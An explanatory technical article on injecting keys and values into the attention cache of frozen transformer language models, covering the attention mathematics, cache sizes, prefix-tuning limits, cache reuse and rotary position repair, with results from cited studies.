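# Injecting information into a frozen transformer through attention keys and values

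## What does it mean to write into the attention of a fixed model?

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that uses attention to carry information from one word to another. For each word it processes, the network computes a vector and compares it with stored vectors called keys. How closely they match determines how much the network takes from a second set of stored vectors, called values. Key-value (KV) injection means adding, editing or replacing keys and values from outside, so that the model uses content it did not compute from its current input. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Researchers have used the technique to give language models a memory of earlier conversations, to change their style of reasoning, and to pass context from one robot controller to another.

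### One token's path through the model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a small open-weight model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it.

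A standard layer makes two additions, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write in essentially this form (leaving out some rescaling steps):

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Attention is the only step where one token's vector can affect another's.

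An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines what happens next. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token it may read, and divides by the square root of the key's width d, because very large scores would leave almost no gradient for training to work with. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

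sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ

If a head reads two tokens with scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first token's value. The weights add up to one even when no key matches the query well, so a head always reads from at least one token.

Elhage and colleagues stress that keys and values do separate jobs in this formula. A token's key determines how much weight the token receives, and its value determines what the token contributes at that weight. Changing only the values therefore leaves that layer's attention pattern unchanged, while changing only the keys redirects attention among the existing values.

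Each head then projects its output back to the full width of the residual stream, and the layer adds up the results. In a decoder-only model, the usual design for text generation, a causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The next layer computes new queries, keys and values from the updated stream. A token's key at layer 20 therefore reflects information from earlier tokens that the nineteen layers below have added to its vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every entry in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token.

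Some transformers also have cross-attention layers, in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, such as an encoded prompt. These layers are a natural place to inject outside content. In *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs*, Jeong (2026) points out that decoder-only models lack them. Their attention heads were trained only on earlier tokens of the same sequence, so injected content must enter through those heads or through a new path added beside them.

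### The cache and its size

Because of the causal mask, a later token can never change the key or value of an earlier one, so the model can compute each key-value pair once, store it in the KV cache, and reuse it for every token that follows. Prefill is the pass over the prompt that fills the cache. Generation then adds the pairs of one new token at a time and reads everything stored so far. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calls the cache "write-once per token and read-forever". KV injection breaks the write-once rule but relies on later tokens still reading whatever is stored. The attention formula does not depend on where a stored pair came from, so an injected vector enters the same dot products and weighted sum as one the model computed.

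Most open-weight models have fewer key-value heads than query heads. In grouped-query attention, described in *GQA* (2023) by Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, each group of query heads shares one key head and one value head, which shrinks the cache. *PeekKV* (2026) lists Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen as models that use it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share any key-value pair written for one key-value head.

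The attention formula by itself takes no account of word order. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), introduced in *RoFormer* (2021) by Su, Lu and colleagues, adds this information by splitting each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotating pair r, at position m, through the angle mθᵣ, where θᵣ = b^(−2r/d) and b is classically 10,000. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shows that the two angles subtract in the dot product of a query and a key, so the result depends on position only through the distance between them. Values usually stay unrotated. The cache normally holds keys after rotation, so every stored key already carries a position, and anyone who writes a key has to choose one. Li identifies inconsistent position numbers as the most common source of engineering mistakes.

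The size of the cache follows from the architecture:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number

The factor of two covers keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads of width 128 and 2 bytes per number, according to the configuration reproduced in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). That gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token, and 16 GiB at the model's limit of 131,072 tokens. Each cached token holds 65,536 numbers, sixteen times as many as the vector that entered the first layer, so writing at every layer can set many more numbers than changing that vector.

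Newer designs leave less cache to write into. Qwen3.6-27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers. The other 48 fold the past into a fixed-size state, so they have no list of key-value pairs to append to. *Minima-KV* (2026) puts the model's cache at 65,536 bytes per token, half that of the much smaller Llama model. DeepSeek-V2 stores one compressed vector of 576 numbers per layer instead of separate keys and values, so a write has to target either that vector or the keys and values the model derives from it. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that cache size varies about 160-fold across 15 architectures, from 305 GiB per million tokens for Llama-3.1-70B to 1.9 GiB for Jet-Nemotron-2B.

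### Four ways of writing

The most direct write appends new pairs. Jeong's decoder-only study worked with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and kept a bank of memory vectors beside it. Learned matrices project the bank into keys and values, which go in front of the model's own at every layer:

K → [K_memory ; K]

V → [V_memory ; V]

Every input token can attend to the appended keys and values, and the model processes them as if they came from earlier tokens. These additions can be very small. *Prometheus Mind* (2026) adds one key-value pair at a single layer, 97% of the way up the stack, and only while the model generates its first token. Without that time limit, the model got stuck repeating the injected name.

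A second way is to add something to pairs that already exist. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, run prefill as usual and then shift the cached key and value of one prompt token at each layer:

K* = K + cₖSₖ

V* = V + cᵥSᵥ

The vectors S are the average differences between the cached states of prompts that contain worked reasoning and those of prompts that contain only final answers. The coefficients c set how strongly the vectors are applied. The number of key-value pairs stays the same. Blending is similar but also scales down the original vector.

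Another method is to replace a cached value entirely. *SinkTrack* (2026) first tried this by replacing the first token's cached value with a vector of outside information. It used the first token because many attention heads place heavy weight on that position whatever it contains, a pattern called the attention sink. Learned attention patterns were sensitive to the replacement, so the paper moved to a softer form of injection.

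The last option leaves the model's own attention alone and reads the injected pairs through a separate branch. One of Jeong's designs inserts a new attention layer after each original one. Its output c enters the residual stream through a learned gate β:

h′ = h + βc

The gate starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. Unlike appended pairs, the injected pairs do not compete with the model's own pairs for attention weight, because the branch has its own softmax.

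A design can append key-value pairs and still leave little of the selection to the model. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (Jeong, 2026) describes some designs that let the model's attention select from the whole memory, and others that retrieve an entry first and pass only the result to the model. One of the latter, an associative memory, passes its result as extra key-value pairs. When such a system answers correctly, it is the added parts that found the right memory.

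### What "frozen" allows

According to Jeong, "frozen" usually means that training does not update the original weights but the intermediate layers remain accessible. KV injection needs that access, so it suits open-weight models and companies that run their own models. A customer who can only send text to a model cannot use KV injection.

A good deal of training may still happen outside the original weights. Belitsky and colleagues train nothing; they average cached vectors and search a small grid for good strengths. Jeong trains an adapter, a small added network, by passing the error signal back through the frozen model. In the encoder–decoder study, the adapter version with inserted attention has about 16.8 million parameters, 0.6% of the model's size. After training, the adapter is fixed too, and only the contents of the memory change. *CKT-WAM* (2026), which transfers context between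 robot controllers, likewise keeps every attention head and projection matrix of the receiving model at its pretrained values, and the injected context supplies keys and values but never queries. A trained adapter can learn something about the task itself, so a higher score with a frozen model does not by itself show that the model used the particular content injected.

Prompting, fine-tuning and compact weight updates such as LoRA are more familiar ways to achieve similar ends. The model also turns prompt text into keys and values, computing them layer by layer, whereas injection supplies them directly and can supply vectors that no text would produce. Fine-tuning and LoRA change the weights, which alters how the model handles every later input. An injected key-value pair affects only the computations that read it, directly or through later tokens, and is lost when the cache is discarded.

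The closest alternative is to edit the residual stream, usually by adding a steering vector to a token's running vector at a chosen layer, often again at every generated token. Belitsky and colleagues argue that such edits compound as they pass through the layers above and into later tokens, while a cached key-value pair, once changed, is not processed further. An image-generation experiment in *Scaffold Then Internalize* (2026) also supports editing keys and values. Overwriting one block's hidden state with features from an image encoder gave an FID of 212.5 (a distance from real images, so lower is better), which the paper calls a catastrophic failure. It failed because the overwrite discarded everything the earlier blocks had computed, whereas replacing keys and values left that information intact on the residual path. But overwriting is much harsher than steering, which adds a vector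 without erasing the stream, so this result should not count against steering in general.

### What, where, and to what effect

Three questions run through the research on KV injection: what to write, at which layers to write it, and whether the model uses it.

The content of the injected pairs may matter as much as how they enter the model. Two of Jeong's designs for GPT-2 both present their memory as appended pairs, but one blends each new turn of conversation into the whole memory bank, while the other overwrites only the few slots that match best. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the blending design had a retention score below 0.4% at the smaller memory size, while the slot design was among three that scored between 7% and 18%. With ten times the memory, the scores of all six designs in the study converged. This evidence comes from one small model and one dataset.

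Existing designs write at different layers. *Prometheus Mind* writes almost at the top of the stack, even though a key-value pair can influence only the layer where it is written and those above it, which would seem to favour writing lower. Jeong appends pairs at every layer, and Belitsky and colleagues also make their edits at every layer.

Whether the model uses the content is the hardest of the three to establish, and attention weights are a poor guide to it. *The Gate Always Closes* (2026) injected four extra slots into a frozen model that handles images and text. The slots drew 13.5% of the attention from answer-side tokens, about twenty times the chance level, but the distribution of that attention across layers had the same shape when the slots held only zeros. The paper concludes that the slots act as a sink, and that attention to them is not evidence that the model does or doesn't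 use their content.

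## What does an added key-value pair do to a layer and to the layers above it?

Appending a key-value pair to a head's cache takes attention away from the model's own tokens and adds the pair's value to the head's output. Within one layer, both effects follow exactly from the softmax. The effects on the layers above are harder to predict, because those layers compute their queries, keys and values from a residual stream that the pair has already changed.

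### The mixture formula

Suppose a query has scores sⱼ with the model's own tokens, whose values are vⱼ, and scores tᵢ with the injected pairs, whose values are uᵢ. Let Z be the sum of exp(sⱼ) and Z′ the sum of exp(tᵢ). The softmax now divides by Z + Z′ instead of Z:

output = (Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)vⱼ + Σᵢ exp(tᵢ)uᵢ) / (Z + Z′)

The sum over the model's own tokens equals Z times the head's original output, o. The sum over the injected pairs equals Z′ times ū, the average of the injected values weighted by the attention each one receives. The injected mass, λ = Z′ / (Z + Z′), is the share of the query's attention that goes to the injected pairs. Substituting these in gives

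output = (1 − λ)o + λū

so the output moves a fraction λ of the way from its original value to the injected average.

Take a head that reads two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, values of 1 and 0. Its output is 0.731. Now append one pair with a value of 3:

| Score of the injected pair | λ | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| No pair | 0 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.935 |
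| 2 | 0.422 | 1.689 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 2.646 |

The value is 3 in every case, and only the match between query and key differs. Because λ depends on the query, the same pair can dominate the output for one token and barely affect it for another.

Many injected pairs can together take most of the attention even if each matches the query poorly. For example, 1,000 pairs with a score of 0, each a worse match than either real token, take 1,000 / 1,010.1, or 99%, of the attention. This leaves the head's original output with a weight of 1%, even if the injected values are useless.

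A long context weakens the injection in the same way. If 1,000 more real tokens, each with a score of 0, join the original two, the injected pair with a score of 4 drops from 84% of the attention to 5%. It would need a score of 8.6 to get back to 84%. In general, if Z grows a hundredfold, an injected pair's score must rise by ln 100, or about 4.6, to keep the same share of attention.

### Editing a pair that already exists

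The effect of editing a cached pair depends on whether the edit changes the value or the key. If token j receives weight wⱼ and its value changes by ε, the output changes by exactly wⱼε. In the two-token example, the second token has a weight of 0.269, so raising its value by 1 raises the output by 0.269. If a token receives 0.1% of the attention, the output changes by only a thousandth of the edit.

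A key edit δ changes the token's score by Δ = q·δ/√d, and this multiplies the odds of attending to it by exp(Δ):

wⱼ′ / (1 − wⱼ′) = exp(Δ) × wⱼ / (1 − wⱼ)

Raising the second token's score by 2 takes its weight from 0.269 to 0.731, and raising it by 4 takes it to 0.953. The odds grow exponentially with the score, while the weight levels off just below 1. The output in this example stays between 0 and 1 however large the key edit is, because the head can only average the values it has, whereas editing a value can change the output by any amount.

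The effect of a key edit δ also depends on the query. The edit raises the score for a query that points in its direction and lowers it for one that points the other way. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each key, so one edit can increase attention to that key in some heads and reduce it in others. Belitsky and colleagues set separate strengths for key and value edits, which makes sense because key edits act through an exponential and value edits act proportionally.

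### How a write spreads upwards

If a key-value pair is added at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, the next token passes through layers 1 to 19 exactly as it would have without the pair. At layer 20, the attention heads read the pair and their outputs change. This changes everything the token computes in layers 21 to 32, including the keys and values it caches there. The token after it reads both the injected pair at layer 20 and the altered keys and values in the higher layers. Deleting the pair at this point would not undo its effects, because the altered keys and values would remain in the cache.

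Layers 1 to 19 stay unaffected only while the text stays the same. Once the injection leads the model to choose a different word, that word becomes new input to every layer, starting from the first. A pair written at the top layer can affect later tokens only by changing the chosen words or by having those tokens attend to it directly, because there is no higher layer to store its effects.

Adding a vector to a prompt token's residual stream just before layer 20, during prefill, changes that token's keys and values in all thirteen layers from 20 to 32. Editing the token's cached key-value pair at layer 20 after prefill changes only that pair, because the pairs at layers 21 to 32 are already cached and are not recomputed. A cache edit meant to change the token's keys and values at several layers therefore has to modify the pair at each one.

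### Trained pairs at every layer

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced the best-known method of adding key-value pairs at every layer. It places a short run of artificial positions, which correspond to no words, before the input. Training adjusts their keys and values directly while the model stays frozen. One prefix serves every input of a task, such as turning tables of data into sentences. A prefix can also hold a document instead of a task.

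Soft prompting trains only input vectors, which need not match any real word, and the model computes the keys and values from them. Prefix-tuning sets key-value pairs directly, so it can reproduce any soft prompt by copying its pairs, and can also use pairs that no soft prompt would produce.

Li and Liang found that training the prefix directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate, so they generated it from a smaller matrix through an MLP, which they discarded after training. On three table-to-text datasets with GPT-2, a prefix with 0.1% as many parameters as the model performed about as well as full fine-tuning. It beat adapters of the same size by an average of 4.1 points of BLEU, a measure of word overlap with reference texts. The prefix fell further behind fine-tuning when summarising news with BART, an encoder–decoder model. The 0.1% prefix scored 35.05 on ROUGE-L, another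 overlap measure, against 37.25 for fine-tuning, and a prefix twenty times larger scored 36.05.

### Can a prefix redirect attention?

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work* (2023), Petrov, Torr and Bibi argued that a prefix cannot teach a frozen model everything, even though it can match fine-tuning on some tasks. They concluded from the mixture formula that a prefix cannot change how a head divides its attention among the real tokens, and that it can only bias the layer's output.

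Within a single layer, appending pairs multiplies every real token's weight by the same factor, 1 − λ, so the ratios between those weights don't change. In the example above, an injected pair with a score of 2 lowers the two real weights from 0.731 and 0.269 to 0.422 and 0.155, and their ratio stays at 2.72. With one injected pair, ū is also the same vector for every input, so the layer's output always moves towards the same point and the input affects only how far it moves.

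A longer prefix can in principle also vary the point that the output is pulled toward, since different queries may favour different injected pairs. Petrov and colleagues found that trained prefixes barely do this, with the split of attention among prefix positions staying nearly constant across inputs. They suspect the cause is a conflict in their formulation, where a single vector has to produce both a key that attracts attention and a value that points the right way. Training the key and the value separately would remove that conflict. The argument also covers only appended pairs, since editing a real token's key changes the ratios of attention among real tokens.

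Petrov and colleagues tested the idea on very small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all the weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a prefix of length one instead, its accuracy was 0%. The model had learned to pick the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

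Prefixes worked much better when the model had already learned the skill. A one-layer model with four heads was trained on four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit, and adding two to each digit. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A trained prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. In a deeper model, a prefix combined two skills, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit appeared, which the model had never learned to do.

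On this account, a prefix works mostly by selecting among skills the model already has. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) offers some support from a trained language model. It used prefixes to make GPT-2 label parts of speech, then identified the attention heads that mattered most for the task. The model was right 93.2% of the time with only the 96 most important of its 144 heads, and 1.9% of the time with only the other 48, which is worse than always guessing the most common label.

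### What changes over several layers

Petrov and colleagues also worked out what a prefix in one layer does to attention in the next. They left out the MLP, the residual connection and the rescaling steps. Let oᵢ be token i's original output from the lower layer, and let H combine the upper layer's query and key matrices, so that the original score between tokens i and j is oᵢ·Hoⱼ (up to a constant). If the lower layer has one injected value u and the same λ for every token, the new score is

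(1 − λ)² oᵢ·Hoⱼ + λ(1 − λ) u·Hoⱼ + terms that are the same for every j

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the prefix has two remaining effects. First, the differences between the original scores shrink, to about a third of their size when λ is 0.42, which flattens the attention pattern. Second, each token j's score rises or falls according to j's own content, regardless of which token attends to it. The prefix can therefore redirect attention in the next layer, for instance towards a particular kind of token. Unlike fine-tuning, it can't change H, which determines how a query's content interacts with a key's. In a real model, the residual connection would weaken the flattening, and the MLP would make both effects less regular.

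The prefix failed on the counting task even in a four-layer model. Petrov and colleagues gave LoRA and the prefix the same number of trainable parameters, and LoRA reached 92% while the prefix reached 0%. They acknowledge that these are toy problems and that it is still unclear how far the limits apply to large pretrained models.

### A reply from larger models

In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) agree that prefix-tuning does badly on modern language models but give a different reason. They trained a prefix on LLaMA2-7B-Chat and plotted the final layer's attention among the real tokens, leaving out the prefix and rescaling the rest. The pattern had changed considerably, so they conclude that an inability to alter attention cannot explain the poor results.

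This evidence is thin, with one example from each of two datasets, and it does not contradict the derivation. Petrov and colleagues showed that attention can change once its inputs have changed, as they have by the final layer. In LLaMA's first layer, where a prefix does not change the inputs, they found the relative attention unchanged, as the formula requires. The plots rule out a broader claim that people sometimes draw from the 2023 paper, that a prefix does not change attention anywhere in a deep model.

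A second test compared the model's internal representations with those of the untouched model, on a scale where 1 means identical. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B, the similarity was 0.998 after LoRA, and 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796 with prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 positions. A prefix therefore changed the representations far more than LoRA did, and longer prefixes changed them more. Wang, Chen and colleagues treat the drop in similarity as a close approximation of the change in attention, but a bias that varied with the input would also lower the score, even if the attention pattern stayed fixed.

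Their own explanation is that the prefix and the input compete inside one softmax. If every pair had the same score, a prefix of 32 would take half the attention from a 32-token input and 0.3% from a 10,000-token one. A prefix that dominates short inputs will thus have almost no effect on long ones. Their remedy takes the prefix out of the softmax and replaces its pairs with a trained matrix M:

output = o + φ(q)M

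Here φ is a simple fixed function of the query. The term still depends on what the token is looking for, but it takes no attention from the input. They tested it with just one training example per class:

| Task and model | Prefix-tuning | LoRA | PrefixMemory-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date questions, LLaMA2-7B | 21.3% | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Date questions, Qwen2.5-3B | 52.0% | 61.4% | 76.6% |
| Emotion labels, LLaMA2-7B | 5.6% | 36.2% | 45.2% |
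| Emotion labels, Qwen2.5-3B | 21.2% | 26.8% | 37.3% |
| Article topics, LLaMA2-7B | 61.3% | 90.1% | 92.7% |
| Article topics, Qwen2.5-3B | 82.0% | 89.5% | 96.9% |

The new method clearly does better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The method both leaves the softmax and replaces the list of pairs with a matrix, and no experiment keeps the pairs while removing only the softmax competition. The matrix is also bigger, with 16.9 million parameters in LLaMA2-7B against about 8.4 million for 32 pairs per layer. And the paper reports only one learning rate. Li and Liang found prefixes very sensitive to that setting, so poor tuning may account for part of the gap.

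Another measurement fits the 2023 argument better than the reply. In Qwen's final layer, prefix-tuning changed the attention output along a few directions, while the matrix changed it along many. A prefix would have roughly this effect if it mostly pushed the output towards one point.

### Proofs about prompts and prefixes

Theorists have proved that prompts can make some transformers compute almost anything and that they can't make others fit even two simple examples, depending on the transformer's weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) constructs a transformer that can approximate any function from a broad class of smooth ones, given the right soft prompt. The construction divides the possible functions into a finite list, and the prompt picks one. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one trained input vector can select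 any output sequence of a given length, whereas one real token can select only as many sequences as there are tokens in the vocabulary. A follow-up, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), extends the positive results to prompting and prefix-tuning of pretrained transformers. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training produces them.

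Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove that, for a given single layer, there are pairs of examples that no prompt can fit, however long it is. The mixture formula explains why. If two inputs end in the same token, their final queries are identical, so the prompt pulls both outputs towards the same point ū. If the outputs are 0 and 1 and the task needs −1 and 2, ū would have to be both below −1 and above 2. More prompt tokens don't help, because they still average to a single point. In a test with ten-dimensional vectors, lengthening the prompt beyond a certain size stopped reducing the error, while a small LoRA update to the MLP brought it almost to zero.

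They also show that memorising n examples in one layer can take at least n prompt tokens. Their theorem for deeper models is weaker. If no layer's attention or MLP step can increase the distance between two inputs, then no prompt can make the network map different inputs to the same output. Whether attention meets this condition depends on how large the prompt vectors are, so the theorem restricts only prompts whose vectors are of limited size. When they trained a soft prompt on LLaMA 7B, its vectors kept growing until the training error levelled off.

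In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian statistics to model a pretrained network as a predictor that starts with expectations from its training data and updates them based on its input. A prompt or prefix acts as evidence about which task to perform. For some tasks, no prompt or prefix provides enough evidence, and only changing the weights will work.

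The newest results, in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), concern prompts made of real words. The paper proves that deciding whether a prompt of reasonable length can reach a given accuracy is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. It also proves that the prompt's average effect per token shrinks towards zero when the answer is much longer than the prompt. When the prompt is much longer than the query and answer, the model gives an answer almost the same probability whichever query it received, provided the queries have the same length and last token. Prompts that grow in proportion to the answer can avoid both problems in some transformers.

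These two extremes correspond to λ near 0 and λ near 1, but they do not carry over directly to injected pairs. Real words come from a fixed vocabulary, which caps their scores in a given model, so a prompt of real words has to be longer to gain more attention. An injected key can be any vector, so a single pair can score high enough to take most of a head's attention in a context of any fixed length.

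## Is loading a stored cache the same as putting the text in the prompt?

A model can read a passage once, save the keys and values it computes, and load them whenever someone asks a question about the passage. If the saved cache covers every layer and the passage comes first in the prompt, the answer is the same as if the model had read the text again, apart from rounding errors. Loading the cache only saves the work of rereading. The equivalence no longer holds when a system joins separately computed caches, because the model processed each passage without attending to the others.

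### Why the two routes agree

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, proves by induction over the layers that a question placed after a passage cannot change the passage's keys and values. The vectors that enter the first layer depend only on each token and its position, so the passage's vectors start out the same with or without the question. If they are the same when they enter a given layer, they are also the same when they leave it, because the causal mask lets passage tokens attend only to other passage tokens and themselves. The layer therefore also stores the same keys and values for the passage, and the same reasoning applies to every layer above it.

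*InferScale* (Li and Pandey, 2026) extends the proof to the question's tokens. These also enter the first layer unchanged, and they receive information from the passage only through its keys and values. If the loaded pairs equal the ones the model would have computed, every question token gets the same attention output at every layer, and the model's next-word probabilities are the same.

This holds only if the same model produces and uses the cache, since different weights turn the same text into different vectors. The tokens before the passage must also be the same, because the passage's tokens attend to them, and the passage must keep its positions. The system must load the key-value pairs at every layer. If it left out layer 10, the question's tokens could not attend to the passage there, and their vectors above that layer could change. The proof does not cover models whose tokens attend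 in both directions, because in those models the question affects the passage's vectors.

Software that runs language models for many users already relies on this equivalence. Prefix caching, a standard feature, reuses a cache when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026), a benchmark of cache reuse, treats prefix caching as a lossless control. The need for an exact match limits how often it can be used. The paper cites a production service that looked up documents for each request, where prefix caching could serve only 8% of requests.

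The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the choice affects the rest of the answer. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) found that 16-bit runs with and without a cache diverge even when the model always picks the most likely token, and that 32-bit arithmetic shrinks the difference by at least eight orders of magnitude. Li and Pandey compared loaded caches with ordinary prompts in 18 cases at 16-bit precision. Nine answers matched token for token, eight gave the same facts in different words, and one differed, though its facts were still correct.

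### The HotpotQA test

Pustovit tested the equivalence on HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question came with ten paragraphs, and a search step picked two. The model received those two either as text or as a cache precomputed from the same tokens.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B, 500 questions | Llama-3.1-8B, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
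| No paragraphs | 28.4% | 29.5% |
| Paragraphs as text | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Paragraphs as a cache | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Cache without the chat template | 59.2% | 56.0% |

Pustovit reports that loading a stored cache and putting the text in the prompt gave byte-identical answers on all 700 questions. Li and Pandey saw less agreement, perhaps because their open-ended questions allowed longer answers, with more chances for a near-tie between possible next tokens.

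The last row gives results for a cache computed from raw text, without the chat template, which is the set of special markers that mark where the system message and the user's turn begin and end for an instruction-trained model. Leaving out the template lowered scores by 6.0 points on Qwen and 5.5 on Llama. The drop was largest on questions where the model has to find one fact before it can look up another.

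Pustovit also found a subtler mistake. Formatting the system message and the question in separate steps gave Llama a second start-of-text marker and an empty system header, which lowered its score by another 1.5 points. A study can also accidentally give its two conditions different system prompts. Pustovit suspects that errors like these explain earlier reports that injection beats prompting, but did not rerun those studies to check. A missing template on the cache side makes injection look worse, so the explanation works only if the mistake was on the prompt side, for instance if a clean cache was compared with a prompt that contained a duplicate marker.

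The proof can still be used to test such claims. If both routes supply the same tokens at the same positions to the same model, a consistent gap of several points indicates an error in the set-up. Pustovit recommends checking that the cached tokens followed by the new ones exactly match the sequence in the text prompt. One of Pustovit's later experiments seems to fail this check. Answers from cached paragraphs averaged 35 words and those from text averaged 11, at almost equal accuracy. Identical inputs would not produce this difference, so the instructions or formatting probably differed.

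### What loading a cache saves

Loading an unedited cache saves computation but gives the model no ability that it would lack with the same text in its prompt. Pustovit also edits cached values to steer the model's style, and the equivalence does not cover those edits. For a passage of m tokens and a question of q tokens, the attention work in prefill grows with (m + q)². If the passage is already cached, the work grows with q(m + q), which is about 34 times less for a 1,000-token passage and a 30-token question. The model must still process the passage once to create the cache, so the saving depends on how often the system reuses it.

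Li and Pandey's InferScale system applies this to conversation memory. It extracts short facts from a user's past messages, computes their keys and values in advance, and loads the relevant ones when a question arrives. On the LoCoMo conversations, Li and Pandey compared it with Mem0, which inserts the retrieved facts as text. With Llama-3.1-8B and 50 facts, the model took 17 milliseconds to produce its first token with InferScale and 68 with Mem0. With 400 facts, the times were 25 and 343 milliseconds. With 100 simultaneous users and 50 facts per question, InferScale answered 100 questions per second and Mem0 answered 27.

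These times leave out the search for relevant facts. With the search included, InferScale took about 60 milliseconds for 50 facts and Mem0 took 236, but most of that difference comes from InferScale running the search on the graphics processor (GPU). When Mem0 used the same GPU search, its time fell to 87 milliseconds, so loading a cache instead of text was only about 1.4 times as fast for 50 facts. The share of the time saved that comes from loading a cache grows with the amount of text, and it reached 62% at 400 facts.

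The injected pairs still take up memory and attention. InferScale's store averaged 4.8 GB per LoCoMo conversation with Llama-3.1-8B, so a 96 GB GPU could hold about ten conversations. Moving the store to ordinary memory frees space on the GPU, but it added nearly 40 milliseconds per question at 50 facts.

Cached facts use up positions in the context window just as text does, so Pustovit's claim that they avoid its limit is wrong. Pustovit describes them as using zero tokens because only the question passes through the model. After five searches, Llama's new input was 31 tokens long instead of 724, but the keys and values for the other 693 tokens are still in the cache, where they occupy about 87 MiB, and every new token attends to them. The paper's largest test, with 5,000 facts, doesn't show that caching avoids the limit, because it stored the facts as text, retrieved one per question and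 computed its cache only then, which is close to ordinary retrieval.

### Moving a cache to a new position

A memory system rarely needs the same passages in the same order, so it has to reuse caches at new positions. With rotary encoding, each stored key has already been rotated for its old position. *KVBoost* (2026) gives the example of a key cached at position 50, which must be rotated by another 1,000 positions before it can be used at position 1,050.

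Arslan (2026), in *Nexus*, writes the error in an uncorrected key as

Δθᵣ = (new position − old position) × θᵣ

where θᵣ is the rotation per position for the r-th pair of numbers. Arslan's model uses a base of one million. In a head of width 128, a move of 1,000 positions then puts the fastest pair off by 1,000 radians, or 159 full turns, and the slowest by about a thousandth of a radian. The error scrambles some parts of the key and leaves others almost intact.

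The repair is simple because turning a key by *a* positions and then by *b* is the same as turning it by *a* + *b*. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove this in *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* and give an example. One chunk occupies positions 2 to 4, and a second, computed separately, occupies positions 2 to 5. To follow the first chunk, the second must move to positions 5 to 8, so the system turns each of its keys by three more positions. The values were never rotated, so they stay as they are. *Cache Engineering for Agents* (2026) describes a system that moves caches this way without recomputing anything else. Storing the keys in a 16-bit format adds a small error, which *Leyline* (2026) estimates at about 1% to 3% per key entry.

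InferScale instead stores keys before rotation and then rotates them to match the facts' positions in the new prompt, so no old rotation has to be undone. *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) does the same. *LazyAttention* (2026) delays the rotation until the attention step, so requests that put a passage at different positions can share one stored copy.

Arslan measured the error that remains after the repair by inserting cached descriptions of software tools into the context of Qwen2.5-14B and comparing the next-token probabilities with those from ordinary prefill. The probabilities matched when the descriptions stayed at their original position. When Arslan moved the descriptions by 64 to 2,048 positions and rotated the keys correctly, the probabilities differed by 0.008 to 0.038 nats, where zero means identical. The most likely token never changed, though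 Arslan tried only ten queries at each distance. The remaining difference arises because the model computed each description without the context that now precedes it.

Arslan removes this difference by recomputing the end of the inserted block. The method recomputes more of the block the further it has moved. For a move of 256 positions, this was still 1.6 times as fast as ordinary prefill. For a move of 1,024 positions, the default setting recomputed the whole block and saved no time.

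### What separately computed caches lack

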